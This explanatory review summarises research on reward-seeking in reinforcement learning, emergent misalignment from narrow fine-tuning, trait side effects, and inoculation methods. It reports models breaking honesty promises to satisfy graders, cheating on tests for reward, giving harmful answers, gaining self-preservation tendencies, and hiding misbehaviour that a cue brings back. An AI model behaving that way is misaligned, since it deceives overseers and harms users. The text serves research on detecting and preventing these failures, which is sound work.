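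In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or carries out a task, a grader assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or another model. Developers want the model to learn the rule "do the task as intended", but the rule "work out what the grader rewards and do that" fits the training data at least as well. The two rules give the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

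In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second rule reward-seeking and test for it much as other researchers test for planted shortcuts. They change only the model's information about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes too. To do this, they fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They use fine-tuning instead of a simpler statement in the prompt because the model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

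They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
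|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% case, the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished, so the late version followed the grader rather than the leadership whichever way the two disagreed. Its honesty in that case is therefore weak evidence that it would be honest under a different grader.

A more capable model might absorb documents better, which would increase the difference even if the grader had no special role. A second experiment helps to rule this out. It used harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and averaged results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or the leadership. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described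 conflicting preferences between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and all these models came from a single training run.

Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for higher reward. On average, behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version, so the method detects a tendency that the researchers had reason to expect. Reading the model's written reasoning is less reliable: on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

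The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. One course project on one model is limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking. The models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

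### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for spurious correlations is more varied data. Photographs of cows on beaches break the link between cows and grass, and responses from many models weaken the link between bullet points and being preferred. Adding tasks does not break the link between the grader's approval and the reward, because the approval determines the reward in every task. There are no counterexamples like the 56 waterbirds on land, and, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts the grader makes no errors for training to correct. The link is also invariant in the sense of invariant risk minimisation, so a search for stable features would keep it.

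Diverse training may also promote reward-seeking, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* bases on a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

In an invented example, a model can earn the reward in each type of task either by a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader wants, which is called reward-seeking here. Each habit starts 100 times as strong as reward-seeking. There are 1,000 training examples, and each one multiplies the strength of both reward-seeking and the habit for that example's type of task by 1.01.

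| Types of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Stronger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | Habit, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | Reward-seeking, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | Reward-seeking, by 77 to 1 |

Each habit gains only from its own share of the training examples, while reward-seeking gains from all of them. The example assumes that predicting the grader works equally well in every task. If graders differ in ways the model can't detect, reward-seeking will fail in some tasks and grow more slowly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments by measurement.

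Doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so varied training favours it over narrow shortcuts, such as running to the right of a game level because the coin was always there. But varied training doesn't favour intended behaviour over reward-seeking where both earn the same reward. Their rewards differ only where the grader makes mistakes, and there reward-seeking scores higher. A developer who adds a hundred new tasks with carelessly written graders may therefore remove many narrow shortcuts and strengthen reward-seeking at the same time.

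## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Preference data and graded tasks usually cover many kinds of request, but developers also fine-tune language models on a single task. The examples then determine what the model does on that task but not on others.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, where every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. A judge model labelled about 20% of the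 answers misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with human values. The share rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model misaligned on ordinary questions. Because the second control's answers are identical to the original ones, the flaws alone can't explain the effect, which also depends on giving insecure code to someone who did not ask for it.

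Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have since produced the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports it in reasoning models after reinforcement learning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from weakening earlier safety training, which fine-tuning on good answers can also do.

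The insecure code fits both a narrow rule, "write flawed code", and a broad one, "act against the user". According to Zhang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate while training a model on risky financial advice. No run fitted the data equally well while giving clearly better answers elsewhere. They tried only one model and one dataset, so this is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find.

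### Personas as hypotheses

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model might learn the broad rule. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Predicting the words of people and fictional characters requires some model of their personalities, or personas. The formal version of the persona selection model treats later training as evidence about which persona the AI assistant has. Each example raises the weight of personas that would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others.

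An invented example with three personas shows how this works.

| Persona | Weight before training | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | Weight after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 99.7% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Helpful but careless with code | 0.2% | 50% | 66% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 33% |

The careless and malicious personas predict the flaws equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at the two to one set by pretraining, however many examples follow. If users ask for the flawed code, all three personas would presumably supply it about equally often, and the weights would barely move. This matches the result of the control in which users made that request.

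The same reasoning applies to some stranger results. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said the US had 38 states. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a model. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in emergently misaligned versions. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and the researchers could increase or reduce misaligned answers by strengthening or weakening it.

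Naming a persona after seeing a result is easier than predicting the result. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona account is. They also allow that the assistant may have a distribution of personas that shifts with the conversation, which makes the account more realistic but harder to refute.

### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that describing it as an evil persona obscures this. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the training average. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across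 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful fine-tuning.

The −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing it. Open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to three of the four datasets (all except insecure code), and such questions may leave more room for a harmful answer regardless of distance.

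Researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the advice, and insecure code into a conversation about coding. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This drop is hard to explain if only the character implied by the content matters. Models that were only instructed to be evil also showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness.

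This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character. It is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues' version, in which context affects the persona. But they do not say how quickly the effect should fade with distance, and Li and colleagues' measure gives at least a rough estimate.

Superficial features can also mislead researchers about how persistent the misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo it, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

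### Side effects of training 24 traits

Most of these studies start from one surprising result, but Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured side effects systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, cooperation and concern for animals, and wrote at least 100 test questions for each. They increased one trait at a time and measured the change in all the others.

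They used four methods:

- a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples of the trait
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained-only base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B. They excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait had hardly changed.

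On average, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one (median ratio 0.27). Stronger training of the intended trait tended to bring larger side effects. The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the side effects of fine-tuning. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
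| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The same model's average side effects when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
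| The effect in reverse (training B and measuring A to predict the effect of A on B) | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, could read the trait definitions and test questions but had no experimental results. Hunter and colleagues gave it theories to reason from, including simplicity bias and the persona account. None clearly worked better than letting it choose its own approach.

The third row of the table uses no information about the trait being trained. Much of what a forecaster can predict is therefore general drift that follows almost any fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its pretrained version, and the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained and assistant versions. The model refused fewer harmful requests, showed less care for the user and more often said it was sentient. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the training that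 made it an assistant.

Some harmless-sounding traits had harmful side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Fine-tuning a model to say that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

Developers can predict the side effects of a planned fine-tuning run much better by trying it on another model and measuring what changes than by asking a strong model for a forecast. The trial has to use the same training method, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had rather different side effects. A trial can't replace testing the final model, because even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

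All three models were trained on the same examples, which may have raised the 0.71. Examples of one trait inevitably contain hints of others, and Hunter and colleagues can't separate the effects of those hints from the way the models generalise. Some traits are also related by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation. Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, and one judge model scored everything, although a second judge largely agreed with it on a sample. The three models come from two families, and other models may behave differently.

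Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but far from complete. The side effects of training partly resembled correlations between human personality traits, and the traits fell into the same three clusters in every model tested. But the persona selection model doesn't explain why the training method matters so much.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

If the context of an example affects what a model learns from it, developers can change the context instead of the answers. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

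In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the system prompt in training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt instead told the model that it always wrote in capitals, it later used normal capitalisation but still often answered in Spanish.

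Inoculation may work because the instruction reduces the error that drives training. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The error falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push towards Spanish is about a twentieth as strong. The push towards capitals remains because the instruction doesn't mention them. Inoculation makes good use of the same effect that kept LaBonte and Muthukumar's network from learning XOR, where a shortcut left little error to learn from.

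The wording of a prompt added during training affects how much narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow tasks. One dataset was insecure code, and another contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt without that detail did not, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having an extra prompt in training.

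According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning similar to what the company uses for its products. But inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capitals, and some system prompts could still bring out the suppressed traits.

### Variants, and removing a concept during training

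A prompt can inoculate only against traits that it can bring out. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached this adapter to the model with its weights frozen, trained a second adapter on the mixed data, and then discarded the first.

In one test, the training answers were written in French and encoded with a cipher the model did not know. The aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not produce the cipher on request, but the adapters taught it some French without reliably teaching it the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when prompted.

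Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with several other methods, including concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. This method finds directions in the network's internal activity that represent the unwanted concept and removes them during training. For one direction v of length 1, it replaces the activity h with

h − (h · v) v

Concept ablation prevents the network from using the ablated direction to fit the training data, which blocks one way of learning the trait. Inoculation supplies the trait from another source, so the model can fit the data while learning less of the trait itself.

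Across nine tests, adapters gave the best average trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting did better on average than concept ablation, but slightly worse in the three tests where prompts could not bring out the trait. The uncertainty was large, and results varied widely between tests. The researchers devised the adapters themselves, so the comparison is not the most demanding test of concept ablation.

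O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried using a new word as the inoculation prompt. Before any assistant training, they trained the model on documents describing a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems may behave badly. They later fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt that put it in this mode, and tested it without the word.

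In a 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, and average misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The same system prompts had no such benefit without the earlier documents, so the model must have learned something useful from them. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, did about as well on broader misalignment, and better preserved harmless habits such as answering in German. The results did not carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family.

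### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

If an inoculation prompt works like a shortcut, the model may have learned to misbehave whenever something like the prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested for this in April 2026. They also tested two simpler remedies: mixing the bad data with harmless data, and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards.

All three remedies reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but it reappeared when the researchers made the questions resemble the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. The table shows rates of misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

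| Attempted remedy | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless conversations in the mix | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% harmless conversations in the mix | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Users ask for flawed code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |

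The last row qualifies one of Betley and colleagues' original controls, which had seemed to prevent the problem. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind. A large amount of later training removed most of the problem, since the 0.41% in the third row came from only two of the eight questions.

The cue brought back broad misalignment, beyond the flawed code in the training data. This is probably because the harmless examples were ordinary conversations in an ordinary format. They corrected the model's behaviour in that setting, but none combined an everyday question with a coding format, so the mixed data again didn't show how the model should answer in that case. A simpler experiment used recipes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers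 were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

The prompts that would trigger the learned behaviour were harder to predict in inoculated models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of those 90 examples. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave that name at most 1% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt back brought the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at substantial rates, though these varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording could trigger the behaviour.

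The problem was smaller when the training was closer to the reinforcement learning that companies use. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Repeating that prompt later made 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned if another model had written the false answers used in training, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped, reducing the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1. Riché and colleagues found that their basic adapter left fewer and weaker cues than inoculation prompting did, but the version that best preserved the wanted trait left more cues than the basic one.

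Dubiński and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments. After a model learned to cheat for reward, safety training on conversations removed its misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Developers who know which training data were bad can write test questions that resemble them. Without that knowledge, they would have to guess the cue, and there may be too many possibilities to search.
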